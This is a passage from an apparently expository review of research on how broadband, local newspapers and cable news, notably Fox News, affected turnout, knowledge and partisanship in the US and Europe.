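In Norway, turnout rose with broadband from the start. A government programme spread broadband across the country between 2000 and 2008, reaching some municipalities years before others, largely because of terrain, population and existing infrastructure. Ellingsen, Hærnes and Skorge (2024), in *Does High-speed Internet Erode Voter Turnout?*, used this staggered rollout to study local elections from 1995 to 2007 in 399 municipalities. In their preferred analysis, going from no coverage to full coverage raised turnout among eligible voters by 1.3 percentage points. They found a smaller and less certain rise in national elections.

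This result depends more on the method than the German one does. In two of the five main analyses, the effect was close to zero. One of these allowed turnout trends to differ according to how urban, populous and young a municipality was before the rollout. But when Ellingsen and colleagues compared the 189 municipalities that gained coverage in time for the 2003 election with the 210 that did not, they estimated a gain of 1.7 points. Future coverage also did not predict earlier turnout, as it might have if broadband had gone to places where turnout was already rising. The Norwegian study is good evidence that turnout did not fall much, but weaker evidence that it rose.

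Malaysia differs from the European cases because its government was semi-authoritarian. Miner (2015) used each area's distance from the main internet cables to estimate the effect of internet use there, and found that internet use moved votes from the governing party to the opposition. Later papers disagree about what he found on turnout. Gavazza and colleagues report that he found higher turnout in areas with more internet use, while Poy and Schüller report that he found no effect.

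| Study | Elections | Source of variation | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | West Germany, all levels, 1995–99 and 2004–08 | Distance to telephone exchange | Down 3.4 to 3.6 points from no access to full access |
| Gavazza and colleagues | England, local, 2006–10 | Rainfall | Down about 0.21 points per extra point of households with broadband |
| Campante and colleagues | Italy, parliamentary, 1996–2013 | Position in telephone network | Down until 2008, then essentially reversed |
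| Poy and Schüller | Trento, parliamentary, 2008 and 2013 | Staged upgrade | Up 3.3 points after 18 months or more |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | Norway, local, 1995–2007 | Staggered rollout | Up 1.3 points from no access to full access |
| Miner | Malaysia, legislative | Distance to main cables | Up or unchanged (later papers disagree) |

### Why the results differ

The most promising explanation is that broadband displaced media that covered politics. In Germany, it seems to have replaced some television viewing, which had exposed people to national politics, and turnout fell mainly in national and state elections. In England, it drew readers away from local newspapers, and turnout fell in local elections. Gentzkow found a similar pattern when television drew Americans away from newspapers and radio.

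In Norway, the internet displaced little use of other media. Average time online rose from 19 minutes a day in 2000 to 60 minutes in 2007, yet people watched as much television as before and cut back on newspapers and radio only gradually. Norway also had a strong public broadcaster, and *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* finds that its television service raised turnout when it first arrived. Ellingsen and colleagues cite research showing that broadband did not reduce the circulation of local newspapers, and that these papers began to print more serious news. They suggest that broadband could lower turnout in countries with weak public broadcasters.

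But the evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence on turnout. Gavazza and colleagues counted printed newspapers, and Ellingsen and colleagues object that some readers may have moved to the same papers' websites. The Norwegian survey of media habits did not record where people lived, so it cannot show whether people in places with broadband changed their habits more than people elsewhere. Displacement is also easy to find after the fact, since most countries have at least one older medium that lost part of its audience in these years.

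Broadband lowered turnout in English local elections, raised it in Norwegian ones and had no clear effect in German ones, so the type of election explains little by itself. The effect seems to depend on whether people gave up the medium that covered the election. A good test would be to compare local and national elections in England, where switching from older media to the internet should have reduced local turnout more. Gavazza and colleagues tried this with the 2010 general election, but they had only 530 constituencies and the results were inconclusive.

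Another possible explanation is that social media changed how the internet affects turnout. The German study covers a period when the web consisted mostly of linked pages, and people who wanted political news had to look for it. By 2013 all the major Italian parties were on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, where their supporters could pass messages on to friends who had not asked for them. In the experiment in China mentioned earlier, free access did little until people were encouraged to use it, and a friend's post may provide similar encouragement.

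The best evidence for this comes from Italy, because the effect changed within one country. But the new party and social media arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate in the national study. Results from Trento suggest that social media mattered even without gains for the new party. Still, social media doesn't seem to be essential, since Facebook became popular in Norway only towards the end of the rollout there.

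Whether the government controls the older media should matter too. Malaysians who gave up pro-government news for opposition websites could end up knowing more about politics, while Germans who gave up the public broadcaster's evening news for computer games probably knew less.

The estimates disagree partly because the German and Norwegian ones in the table are effects of access, while the English one is an effect of use. In Norway, full coverage raised the share of households with a subscription by only about 15 percentage points. If broadband affected turnout only through the households that subscribed because of it, it raised their turnout by about nine points (1.3 / 0.15). In Germany, living beyond the distance limit reduced subscriptions by about as much as it reduced availability, so the effects of access and use should both be around three and a half points.

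Converting every estimate to an effect of use therefore widens the disagreement, and it cannot change the direction of any effect. Turnout would rise by about nine points among new Norwegian users, fall by three or four among new German users, and fall by more than 20 if the English estimate held all the way from no broadband to universal broadband.

Differences in method can explain why studies disagree about turnout. Czernich (2012) found that broadband raised turnout in Germany's 2005 federal election, using a municipality's distance from its exchange as the instrumental variable. Falck and colleagues object that distance may also reflect other differences between places, and that only the 4,200-metre limit determines whether people can get broadband at all. Poy and Schüller report that two early American studies, by Larcinese and Miner (2012) and Jaber (2013), also found higher turnout.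 Ellingsen and colleagues argue more generally that places with poor connections may differ from others in ways that researchers cannot observe. This criticism applies less to Falck and colleagues, who followed changes in the same municipalities over time.

Information became easier to get everywhere, so that change cannot explain why access lowered turnout in some places and raised it in others. The fall in West Germany fits the view that easier access to media draws people away from politics, while the results from Norway and Trento fit the view that easier access to information brings them in. The effects were mostly no more than a few points, which fits the view that voters lack a motive to learn, but that view does not explain why their direction varied.

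### Whether broadband polarized voters

In Europe, broadband did not systematically move votes to the extremes. Falck and colleagues found no consistent gains for any type of party in Germany. In some versions of their analysis, small non-fringe parties gained up to two percentage points, and far-left parties lost slightly. Gavazza and colleagues found no effect on parties' vote shares in England.

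In Trento, the established centre-left parties gained 3.7 points where the faster service had arrived, the established centre-right parties lost 2.4, and the far right gained about half a point. These shifts were smaller and not statistically significant in places that had had the service for more than 18 months. In Norway, both the Socialist Left Party and the right-wing Progress Party won more votes as coverage grew, which looks a little more like polarization, but only the Socialist Left gained seats.

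Falck and colleagues suggest that party support in Germany stayed the same because people read only news that agreed with them. This is possible, but support could also have stayed the same because people went online for films and games rather than news. Vote shares are a poor measure of affective polarization, because Social Democrats and Christian Democrats can come to despise each other's parties without changing how they vote.

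Studies in the United States have looked at hostility directly. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017), in *The Hostile Audience*, used differences in state laws on where companies could lay cables, which made broadband cheaper to build in some states than in others. They found that access to broadband increased hostility towards the other party. It also led partisans to visit partisan news sites more often, as the argument about biased readers predicts.

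Americans also became more loyal to their party when voting. Trussler, in *Get Information or Get in Formation*, found that people with more exposure to high-speed internet were less likely to split their ticket between federal and local races. Incumbents also lost some of their usual advantage. These changes may not reflect hostility toward the other party. A voter who used to read about the local congressman's work on a new bridge, and now reads mostly about the president, has less reason to cross party lines for the congressman. In English local elections, however, broadband seems to have helped incumbents.

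Vaeth's model of unbiased voters could also explain more straight-ticket voting, since people's views on different issues become more aligned when information is easier to get. Trussler points instead to voters shifting their attention towards national politics. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the same voters had changed their opinions or had only stopped noticing local candidates.

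*Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) provides the main evidence against blaming the internet for American polarization. It combined several measures of polarization and found that polarization had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet, especially people over 65. If internet use were the main cause, polarization should have grown faster among the young.

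This is consistent with the broadband study. Suppose the gap between people's warmth toward one party and the other grew by 10 points among young adults and 20 among older people, and that using the internet adds five points to a person's gap. If 90% of the young and 30% of the old use the internet, internet use would account for 4.5 of the 10 points among the young but only 1.5 of the 20 among the old. Broadband would still make its users more hostile, as Lelkes and colleagues found, but something else would have caused most of the growth in hostility, particularly among older people.

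Comparing age groups can also miss indirect effects. Retirees who never go online may still watch television hosts who get their stories from the internet, or vote for politicians who have learned to attract attention there. But Norway is evidence against the idea that fast internet is enough to polarize a country. Almost all Norwegian households could get broadband by 2008, and Ellingsen and colleagues, citing later work by Boxell and colleagues, report little evidence that polarization increased there.

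*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined surveys from more than 100 countries with data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for everyday web use. People became less likely to approve of their government when 3G arrived, but only where the internet was uncensored. The effect was stronger where the government censored the traditional press. This fits Miner's finding that the internet reduced the governing party's vote in Malaysia.

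In European elections, 3G reduced support for governing parties and helped anti-establishment populists. Losing faith in the government is different from polarization, because supporters of every party can lose faith at the same time. Still, the popul­ists' gains contrast with the early German results, where broadband did not help fringe parties. Falck and colleagues' data end in 2008, before most people had mobile internet and before populist parties had built large followings on social media.

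## What happens when local newspapers open and close

Local news becomes harder to get when a town's newspaper closes and easier to get when one opens, while access to national news stays the same. Openings and closures therefore isolate the effect of political information better than the arrival of broadband does, because broadband brought films and games along with the news.

### Openings and closures since 1869

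For *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson collected records of American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004. They compared counties that gained or lost a paper with other counties in the same state over the same period. In more than a thousand cases, the paper that opened or closed was the county's only daily.

Between 1869 and 1928, when newspapers had little competition from radio and none from television, each additional paper raised turnout among eligible voters by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of this came from the first paper in a county, which raised turnout by one point. Later papers added less, partly because many of their readers already read the first one. The first paper increased the share of people reading any newspaper by 25 points, so reading one seems to have raised a person's chance of voting by about four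 points (1 / 0.25).

Newspapers tend to open in growing towns, which could distort the comparison. But newcomers vote less than long-standing residents, so growth should make the effect look smaller than it is. Trade and financial papers also opened in growing towns but did not raise turnout, which makes it more likely that political news caused the increase in turnout.

After television arrived, an extra newspaper no longer had a measurable effect on turnout in presidential elections. The estimated effect on turnout in congressional elections stayed about the same, though the estimate is imprecise. Television covered presidents well but individual members of Congress badly, so newspapers probably kept their influence in races where voters had no good substitute for them.

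Gentzkow and colleagues also use the four-point figure to estimate how much of television's effect on turnout came from displacing newspapers. Television reduced the share of people who followed the campaign in a newspaper by about 11 points, which would lower turnout by about half a point (0.11 × 4). That is a quarter of the two-point drop in midterm turnout that television caused over a decade. The rest must have had other causes, such as the loss of radio news.

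Many early papers openly supported a party, but the arrival of a Republican or Democratic paper had no detectable effect on the parties' vote shares. Gentzkow and colleagues could rule out these papers persuading more than about 3% of their readers to switch sides. Readers may have allowed for a paper's declared bias, or the papers may have adopted the politics their town already had. Either way, newspapers in this period raised turnout without moving many voters between parties, as the first of the four views predicts.

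### Cincinnati, Denver and Seattle

The *Cincinnati Post* was selling 27,000 copies a day when it closed on the last day of 2007, while its rival, the *Enquirer*, sold 200,000. But the *Post* had published more than 80% of the two papers' stories about the Kentucky suburbs. The closing date followed from a 1977 agreement between the papers to share their business operations for 30 years, so a sudden change in local politics can't explain the timing.

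Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2009), in *Do Newspapers Matter?*, compared 48 Kentucky towns. Some had received almost all their coverage from the *Post*, while others had received nearly half from the *Enquirer*. In the towns that had relied most on the *Post*, fewer people voted in local races the year after it closed, fewer candidates ran, candidates spent less, and incumbents won more often. If a town had received nine percentage points more of its coverage from the *Post* than another town, its number of voters fell by an estimated 1% to 8% relative to the other town. These changes occurred even though the *Enquirer* increased its coverage of the places the *Post* had dominated.

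With so few towns, most of these estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results for candidates and incumbents change direction if each town counts equally instead of in proportion to its population. The effect on turnout is more consistent, although Barack Obama's candidacy in 2008 may have brought out more new voters in some towns than in others. In a later version of the study, Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido report that turnout was still lower in 2010, but the other effects had weakened.

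Evidence from Italy is similar on turnout but different on incumbents. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) found that new papers raised turnout in municipal elections and also helped sitting mayors win re-election. City governments became more efficient, so voters may have had more reason to keep their mayors. News can help good incumbents and hurt bad ones, so its average effect is hard to predict.

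Denver lost the *Rocky Mountain News* in February 2009, and a month later the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* stopped printing and became a website with a much smaller staff. *Dead newspapers and citizens' civic engagement* (Shaker, 2014) used a large government survey to compare civic engagement, such as contacting an official or attending a local group, in each city before and after these changes. Engagement fell significantly in both cities. According to Beaujon (2014), it did not change significantly in eight comparable cities that kept their papers. Engagement in Denver had only partly recovered two years later, according to the BBC's *Why local US newspapers are sounding the alarm*.

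Shaker's result comes from only two cities, and the deep recession of 2009 may have hit them differently from the others. Both cities also kept another daily, so most residents could still read about the council if they wanted to. The result is therefore slightly at odds with the finding that second papers add little to turnout.

One possible reason is that a second paper changes what the first one prints. Susan Greene, who wrote for the surviving *Denver Post*, told the BBC that without a competitor it would be easier for managers to drop a story that the mayor or an advertiser disliked. Kevin Flynn, a former reporter who went into Denver politics, complained in PEN America's *Case Study View From Denver* (2024) that he and his colleagues faced so little scrutiny that they "could all be getting away with murder".

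### When the paper survives but covers less

Most struggling papers cut reporters and print fewer stories about politics rather than close at once. Hayes and Lawless, in *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects*, measured the change in coverage in the largest newspaper serving each of the 435 US House districts. They collected every story that mentioned a House candidate in the month before the 2010 and 2014 elections, more than 10,000 in all.

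The typical race received 2.5 fewer stories in 2014 than in 2010. Papers also mentioned policy issues about 10% less and candidates' personal traits about 33% less. Much of the drop in stories happened because fewer races were competitive. The number of safe seats rose from 316 to 372, and safe seats get less than half as much coverage as competitive ones. If papers had covered each type of race as heavily as before, the average would still have fallen by about 1.8 stories. Shrinking newsrooms and other causes account for the remaining drop of about 0.7 stories.

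Hayes and Lawless then looked at a survey that questioned the same 9,500 people in both years. When a district's coverage fell by 14 stories, residents became 3.9 percentage points less likely to place the Democratic candidate to the left of the Republican. They also became 1.7 points less likely to say how they would vote and half a point less likely to be able to rate their representative. These effects are small. A drop of 2.5 stories would lower the first likelihood by about 0.7 points and the second by 0.3.

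Because the study followed the same people, its findings can't be explained by well-informed people happening to live where the papers are good. They could still be explained by a race becoming boring, so that reporters and residents both lost interest. Hayes and Lawless controlled for changes in campaign spending, which should account for some of this but probably not all.

James Snyder and David Strömberg avoided this problem in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010) by using differences in how closely newspaper markets match congressional districts. A newspaper that sells almost all its copies in one district has good reason to write about that district's representative. A newspaper whose readers are spread across six districts has much less reason to cover any one of the six representatives, since most of its readers cannot vote for that person. The match is closer in some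 places than in others for reasons that have little to do with how interested residents are in politics.

Where the overlap was poor, people were less likely to know their representative's name. The representatives also seemed to do less for their districts. They appeared as witnesses at fewer congressional hearings and voted with their party more often, and their districts received less federal money. Strömberg found a similar pattern for radio in the 1930s, when counties with more listeners got more relief spending. A local paper can therefore benefit even people who never read it, if the possibility of coverage makes their representative work harder.

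### How losing local news makes voting more partisan

Party labels are the easiest political information for voters to get, because they appear on the ballot in most American elections. As Trussler's broadband study suggested, voters have less reason to vote for another party's candidate when they stop hearing what their representative has done locally. National outlets rarely carry such news, because they cannot follow all 535 members of Congress.

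Local newspapers cover legislators differently from national news, according to research cited in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018). In one study of 25 legislators, the median member appeared in about 15 local newspaper articles a month. Of local stories about legislators, 5% were negative and 25% were positive. National coverage concentrates on party leaders and conflict. When a local paper closes, voters may rely on party labels because they know nothing else about the candidates. They may also replace the paper with national news, which gives them more reasons to care about those labels.

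Darr and colleagues tested whether newspaper closures affected split-ticket voting in the 2012 election. They identified 110 newspapers that had closed since 2009, most of them weeklies according to Nieman Lab, and matched the counties that lost them with similar counties that had not lost one. In each county, they measured the gap between Obama's share of the vote and the Democratic Senate candidate's. If Obama won 52% in a county and the Senate candidate won 58%, some voters must have split their tickets.

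Split-ticket voting was 1.9% lower where a paper had closed. Darr and colleagues seem to mean percentage points, since they compare the figure, in Scientific American, with winning margins in House races. They also checked counties that lost a paper in 2013 or 2014, and found that split-ticket voting there in 2012, before the closures, was no different from that in similar counties. If papers had merely closed in places that were already becoming more partisan, these counties would probably have differed too.

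The measure is crude because it uses county totals rather than individual ballots. If one voter in ten backed Obama and a Republican senator, and another one in ten did the opposite, the two groups would cancel out and the county would appear to have no ticket-splitters. The study also covers only one election. Its placebo test helps, but broadband, which made Americans split their tickets less, could still have contributed to the result if it reached the counties with early closures sooner.

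Darr and colleagues also tried to tell the two explanations apart. They reasoned that if people had simply lost information, more of them should leave the lower races on the ballot blank. Instead, they found evidence that voters relied more on party. But this does not show that voters knew as much as before, because someone who has never heard of either Senate candidate may still vote a straight ticket rather than leave the race blank.

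Television had a similar effect half a century earlier. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) compares newspapers in places that got television just before the licensing freeze of 1948 to 1952 with newspapers in places that had to wait. Television reduced newspaper circulation by about 3%. In a sample of 102 papers, it also reduced original local stories by about 10%, or six an issue. National stories from the news agencies fell by a smaller and statistically insignificant amount.

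One possible reason papers cut local news, the one thing television did not offer, is that they had less money to pay reporters. Papers sold local news, national news and sport as a bundle, and revenue from the whole bundle helped pay for reporting. When television provided national news for free and took some of the advertising, that revenue fell. Local stories were expensive because a reporter had to gather them, while a paper that subscribed to a news agency could print as many of the agency's stories as it liked at no extra charge.

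Newspapers do not always respond this way. Angelucci and colleagues cite a study by Lisa George and Joel Waldfogel in which local papers assigned a larger share of their journalists to local news when the *New York Times* expanded into their markets. The expansion did not reduce the local papers' total readership, however, so these papers could probably still afford the reporters.

Television also brought votes for Congress closer to votes for president. In the median county, the Democratic share differed by 6.8 percentage points between the House and presidential races. Full television coverage reduced such differences by about two points. Thinner local papers may explain part of this, but television also gave people more national politics to think about, and the study's data cannot separate the two effects.

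As with broadband, people may vote a straight ticket without disliking the other party. Newspaper closures are fairly good evidence that scarce local information makes voting more partisan, but much weaker evidence that it makes people more extreme or hostile.

### Whether online outlets replace the paper

The internet lowers the cost of publishing local news but not of reporting it, and it doesn't give people a reason to read it. Darr and colleagues cite research showing that local news receives only a tiny share of online traffic, too little to pay for much reporting. Online readers can also skip coverage of the council meeting and go straight to the football results.

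Local television does not fill much of the gap either, because advertisements, sport, weather and traffic leave only a minute or two for local politics. Hayes and Lawless reviewed earlier research that found almost no alternative online sources of local public affairs reporting in the 100 largest US media markets. In 2021, they still considered the prospects of internet start-ups uncertain (*News Hole*).

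Engagement fell in both Seattle, where the closed paper survived online, and Denver, where it did not. This comparison can't isolate the effect of losing the printed paper, because the Seattle website had so few staff that readers lost much of the reporting too. A better comparison would follow towns where a new outlet hired about as many reporters as the old paper had employed. If turnout and ticket-splitting recovered there, the loss of reporting would be the cause of the decline. Otherwise, people had probably depended on the newspaper bundle to get them to read the reporting.

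### Why free newspapers did so little

Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter?*, tested the effect of giving away newspapers in a Virginia county near Washington before the 2005 election for governor. They found 3,347 households that took neither the *Washington Post* nor the more conservative *Washington Times*. They randomly assigned each household to get a free ten-week subscription to the *Post*, a free ten-week subscription to the *Times*, or no subscription, as a control group.

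The free papers did not improve people's answers to three questions about recent news or raise turnout in 2005. Turnout in 2006 was about three percentage points higher among the subscribers, according to official records, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The simplest explanation is that many people did not read the papers. The share who said they read a newspaper at least several times a week rose by only about seven percentage points. If reading a paper raises someone's chance of voting by four points, as it seems to have done a century earlier, that increase in readership would raise turnout by about 0.3 points. The trial could reliably detect only effects of about 3.6 points or more, so its result does not contradict the research on openings and closures.

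The knowledge test was also a poor measure of what people learn from a local paper. Its questions were about the number of American dead in Iraq, a White House official involved in a leak and a nominee to the Supreme Court. Between 75% and 79% of the control group already knew each answer, presumably from television or other sources. None was about Virginia, though people might have learned something new about the state from the newspapers.

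The papers did appear to change votes. Among people who said they had voted, those who received either paper were about nine percentage points more likely to have chosen the Democrat, and the conservative paper had nearly as large an effect as the liberal one. Gerber and colleagues suggest that both papers were full of bad news for Republicans that autumn, and that people may remember an impression after they forget the facts behind it. But the effect is large given that regular readership rose by only seven points. Either the papers influenced many people who said they seldom read them, or the estimate is partly due to chance.

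More fundamentally, the trial tested the effect of receiving a newspaper, while a closure removes one from the town. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido point out that a newspaper can also affect people who don't receive it. Readers pass stories on to people who don't read the paper, broadcasters repeat them, and politicians may behave better because a reporter could be watching. The control group in Virginia kept all these benefits because both papers went on publishing.

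The free subscriptions made existing news free for people who had not wanted to buy it, and few of them read much more of it. This fits the view that most voters lack a motive to learn. When a newspaper closes, its reporting is lost, including any that reached people who never bought the paper. Free access to other news cannot replace that reporting, and neither can a search engine or a chatbot if nobody attends events such as council meetings.

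## What cable news did to votes, knowledge and partisanship

Cable news gave Americans more coverage of national politics than anyone could watch, much of it slanted towards one party. The spread of Fox News, a conservative channel launched in October 1996, shows what happens when a town gains a lot of information that favours one side, whereas newspaper closures show the effects of losing information.

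### The arrival of Fox News

Most American towns had only one cable company, and a company with no spare channels had to drop one to make room for Fox News. Some companies signed up years before others, so neighbouring towns often got the channel at different times. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences to study 9,256 towns in 28 states. By November 2000, about 20% of the towns, with 34% of the population, had Fox on cable.

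DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns within the same congressional district or county, controlling for demographics and the size of the cable system. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox News than in towns that did not. The towns that got Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed, so the difference is unlikely to reflect Fox expanding into places where conservatism was already growing.

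The exact size of the effect is less certain. A comparison without controls shows no gain, and an early draft of the study, which included more towns with unreliable data and gave every town equal weight, found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places the study had counted as lacking Fox on cable in 2000 had it. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but correcting them reduced the estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

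Fox may also have raised turnout. Within counties, the number of votes cast rose by 1.8% more where Fox was available, which is about one percentage point of turnout, since about 56% of adults voted. Within congressional districts, the difference was only 0.5% and statistically insignificant. The increase was concentrated in the more Democratic districts, where DellaVigna and Kaplan think Fox mobilized conservatives who had not been voting. A rise in turnout would fit Campante and Hojman's prediction that a wider range of opinion gives people more reason to vote, but the evidence is weaker than for vote shares and comes from the same flawed availability data.

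Republican candidates for the Senate gained about 0.7 points in towns with Fox News, even though the channel did not cover most of their races. The gain was no larger in New York, where Fox covered Hillary Clinton's campaign heavily and critically. Viewers seem to have become more favourable to Republicans in general, rather than just learning about particular candidates.

### How many viewers Fox persuaded

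A small change in a town's vote can mean a large change among the few people who watch. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore calculated a persuasion rate, the share of viewers not already voting Republican who did so because of Fox:

persuasion rate = (gain in Republican vote share ÷ extra share of residents watching) × turnout correction

The correction allows for people who would otherwise not have voted, and here it is close to 1. The persuasion rate depends mostly on who counts as a viewer. If viewers are all those who remembered watching Fox in the past week, the channel's arrival added an estimated 9% to 13% of residents to its audience, and the rate is between 3% and 8%. If viewers are only those whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour in a week, the arrival added about 3% or 4% of residents, and the rate is between 11% and 28%. The stricter definition gives a higher rate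 because it attributes the same votes to fewer people.

DellaVigna and Kaplan consider two explanations for the persuasion. The first is rational learning. Someone who sees flattering coverage of George W. Bush on an unfamiliar channel can't tell whether the channel is biased or Bush is a good candidate, so it makes sense to give some weight to both possibilities. As viewers learn how conservative the channel is, they should discount its coverage and the effect should fade. The second explanation is that viewers never discount the bias enough, in which case the effect should last.

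The effect had not faded by 2004. The towns that got Fox early moved another 0.2 points towards the Republicans, though this further gain was statistically insignificant. More than half the towns had Fox by 2003, so the towns that got it later should have been catching up. The lasting effect counts against rational learning but doesn't rule it out, because Fox's audience may have grown in the early towns.

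A viewer can also allow for slant and still be misled. Someone who knows that a channel favours Republicans has reason to doubt its praise of Bush, but still doesn't know which embarrassing stories it left out. *Beyond partisan filters* (Bram, 2024) cites a 2020 poll in which 67% of Americans thought their preferred news sources slanted the facts. That awareness gives them little protection if omission is the main problem.

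### Channel numbers and later elections

A few years after 2000, almost every cable subscriber could get Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. The most popular channels usually have low numbers, and a viewer flipping up from one is more likely to stop at channel 25 than to reach channel 65. The number often depended on which slots were free when a cable company added Fox. *The safest time to fly*, a study of social distancing that used the same method, explains that companies usually replaced an existing channel to avoid disturbing the rest of the line-up.

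A typical difference in Fox's channel position (one standard deviation) changed viewing by about two and a half minutes a week, averaged over all households. In 2008, those extra minutes raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about 0.3 points. If all the extra viewing came from one household in 24 watching another hour a week, the Republican share in those households would have to rise by about seven points to produce the same result.

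Cable companies do not seem to have given Fox low channel numbers because they expected local people to like it. Satellite subscribers, who all had the same national line-up, did not watch more Fox in places where cable companies had given it a low number, and its cable position was not correlated with how people had voted in 1996. This makes the method fairly convincing, although the link between channel position and votes is only marginally significant in comparisons within counties. Martin and Yurukoglu found no clear effect of MSNBC on votes.

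They also measured each channel's slant by comparing its language with that of members of Congress. In 2000, for instance, members who said "death tax" were more likely to be Republican. Fox was always to the right of the other channels and moved further right over time, while MSNBC stayed close to CNN until the mid-2000s and then moved left. Fox could apparently have attracted more viewers by being more moderate, so its slant was not just a response to what the audience wanted.

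Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people prefer channels close to their own views and gradually adopt the views of the channels they watch. They used it to estimate how many votes Republicans would have lost if cable companies had never carried Fox.

| Presidential election | Estimated loss in Republican vote share without Fox on cable |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points |
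| 2008 | 6.34 points |

The first figure is close to the estimates from the rollout. The last is hard to believe, because it implies that without Fox, Barack Obama would have won by about 20 points instead of seven, a bigger margin than Ronald Reagan's in 1984. Fox's audience roughly doubled over these years, but that alone can't explain a fourteenfold increase. Much of the rise must come from the model's assumptions about how slant affects viewers and how its influence builds up. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were "larger than we expected".

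### How much cable polarized voters

The same model can produce a feedback loop. A moderate conservative watches some Fox, becomes more conservative, and then enjoys and watches Fox more. When Martin and Yurukoglu simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years, a single cluster of opinion near the centre began to split into two. When they removed the preference for like-minded news, people across the spectrum watched Fox, and opinion as a whole moved to the right without splitting.

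This supports the argument that selective exposure polarizes people, but the simulated change was small, a rise of about 2.5% in ten years in their index of ideological polarization. That is enough to account for all the growth in polarization they found in the public's policy views in a long-running national survey, though the survey trend is so uncertain that there may have been no growth. The index would have to rise by nearly 60% for voters to be as polarized as the House of Representatives.

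Cable fits the age pattern in American polarization better than the internet does. Polarization grew most among people over 65, who watched about twice as much Fox as people under 35 in Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation. However, the model covers only policy views, so it can't show whether cable made viewers dislike the other party more.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested what happens when committed viewers see the other side's news. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find people who watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. Participants reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2022).

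Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 of the 763 people willing to take part and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in prime time for four weeks in September 2020. The other 459 received no offer. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla explain that the paid group had to pass quizzes about the programmes and answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average. The group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

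That month, CNN concentrated on the severity of the pandemic and Donald Trump's handling of it, while Fox concentrated on racial protests and the risk of fraud in postal voting. Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group was 6 points more likely than the others to believe that foreign countries had controlled the virus better, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They were 6 points less likely to think that Joe Biden would end police funding and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also considered the pandemic a more important issue.

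Fox News viewers who switched to CNN rated Trump about 3 points lower on a 100-point scale, but they did not change parties, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. Their views on policing, race and climate change also stayed much the same, as Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. Broockman described their typical reaction as "I still like Trump, but maybe he could do a better job".

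This is good evidence against a strong form of motivated reasoning, in which people reject whatever the other side tells them. Participants learned from CNN without liking it any more than before. But they became more likely to think that Fox would not report it if Trump did something bad, so at least some of them had not fully understood what their usual channel left out.

Two months later, nearly all the viewers had gone back to Fox and most of the changes seemed to have disappeared, though Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. In the experiment in China that inspired this one, people kept reading uncensored news after the encouragement ended. Fox viewers could already switch to CNN with a few button presses but had to be paid to watch it, so taste had kept them away rather than any difficulty in getting the information.

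The fading also suggests another reason why Fox's effect on votes lasted until 2004. Each evening's programmes may renew beliefs that would otherwise weaken, so the effect could last without anyone being permanently persuaded. The lack of an effect on votes in 2020 doesn't contradict the rollout studies, because four weeks is much shorter than four years and most of these participants had firmly chosen a side, while many people in the towns that first got Fox had not.

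### Knowing different things

Broockman and Kalla call this kind of selective reporting "partisan coverage filtering". Both channels do it. For example, CNN was much less likely than Fox to cover Trump's role in the agreements that normalized relations between Israel and two Arab states.

Suppose ten facts matter in an election, five that help each party. Fox viewers learn four of the facts that help Republicans and one that helps Democrats, and CNN viewers learn the reverse. Both groups score five out of ten on a quiz, the same as someone who reads a balanced newspaper and remembers half of it. The two groups would agree on very little about what had happened, but their average scores would show no difference between the channels.

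Surveys show some of this unevenness. Dolan (2020) reports in *Consuming content from Fox News is associated with decreased knowledge of science* that visitors to Fox's website understood the American political system as well as people who used other online sources, but knew less about matters such as the state of the economy. *Partisan Media, Trust, and Media Literacy* found that people who watched Fox on television knew less about COVID-19, but found no significant link between watching CNN and knowledge of the disease. Both results are correlations, so people who already knew less may have been drawn to Fox.

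Stronger evidence comes from *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Pinna, Picard and Goessmann, 2022), which used an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of Fox on vaccination. In May and June 2021, an extra hour of Fox a week in the average household reduced the number of people fully vaccinated each week by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100. The paper found no effect from the other major networks. The Fox effect seems to have come from people under 65 at low risk from the virus, which fits Caplan's argument that people hold on to mistaken beliefs most easily when the mistake does them little harm.

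### Whether the audience is too small to matter

Critics object that few people watch enough cable news for it to have changed the country much. In 2000, about 17% of Americans said they had watched Fox in the past week, but in a smaller sample from five metropolitan areas, only 3.5% had recorded watching a full half-hour of it in their diaries. Research on online news offers similar evidence. Kara-Yakoubian (2021) describes a study in which Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues found that visiting partisan news sites did not increase polarization, and that such sites made up a tiny part of what people looked at.

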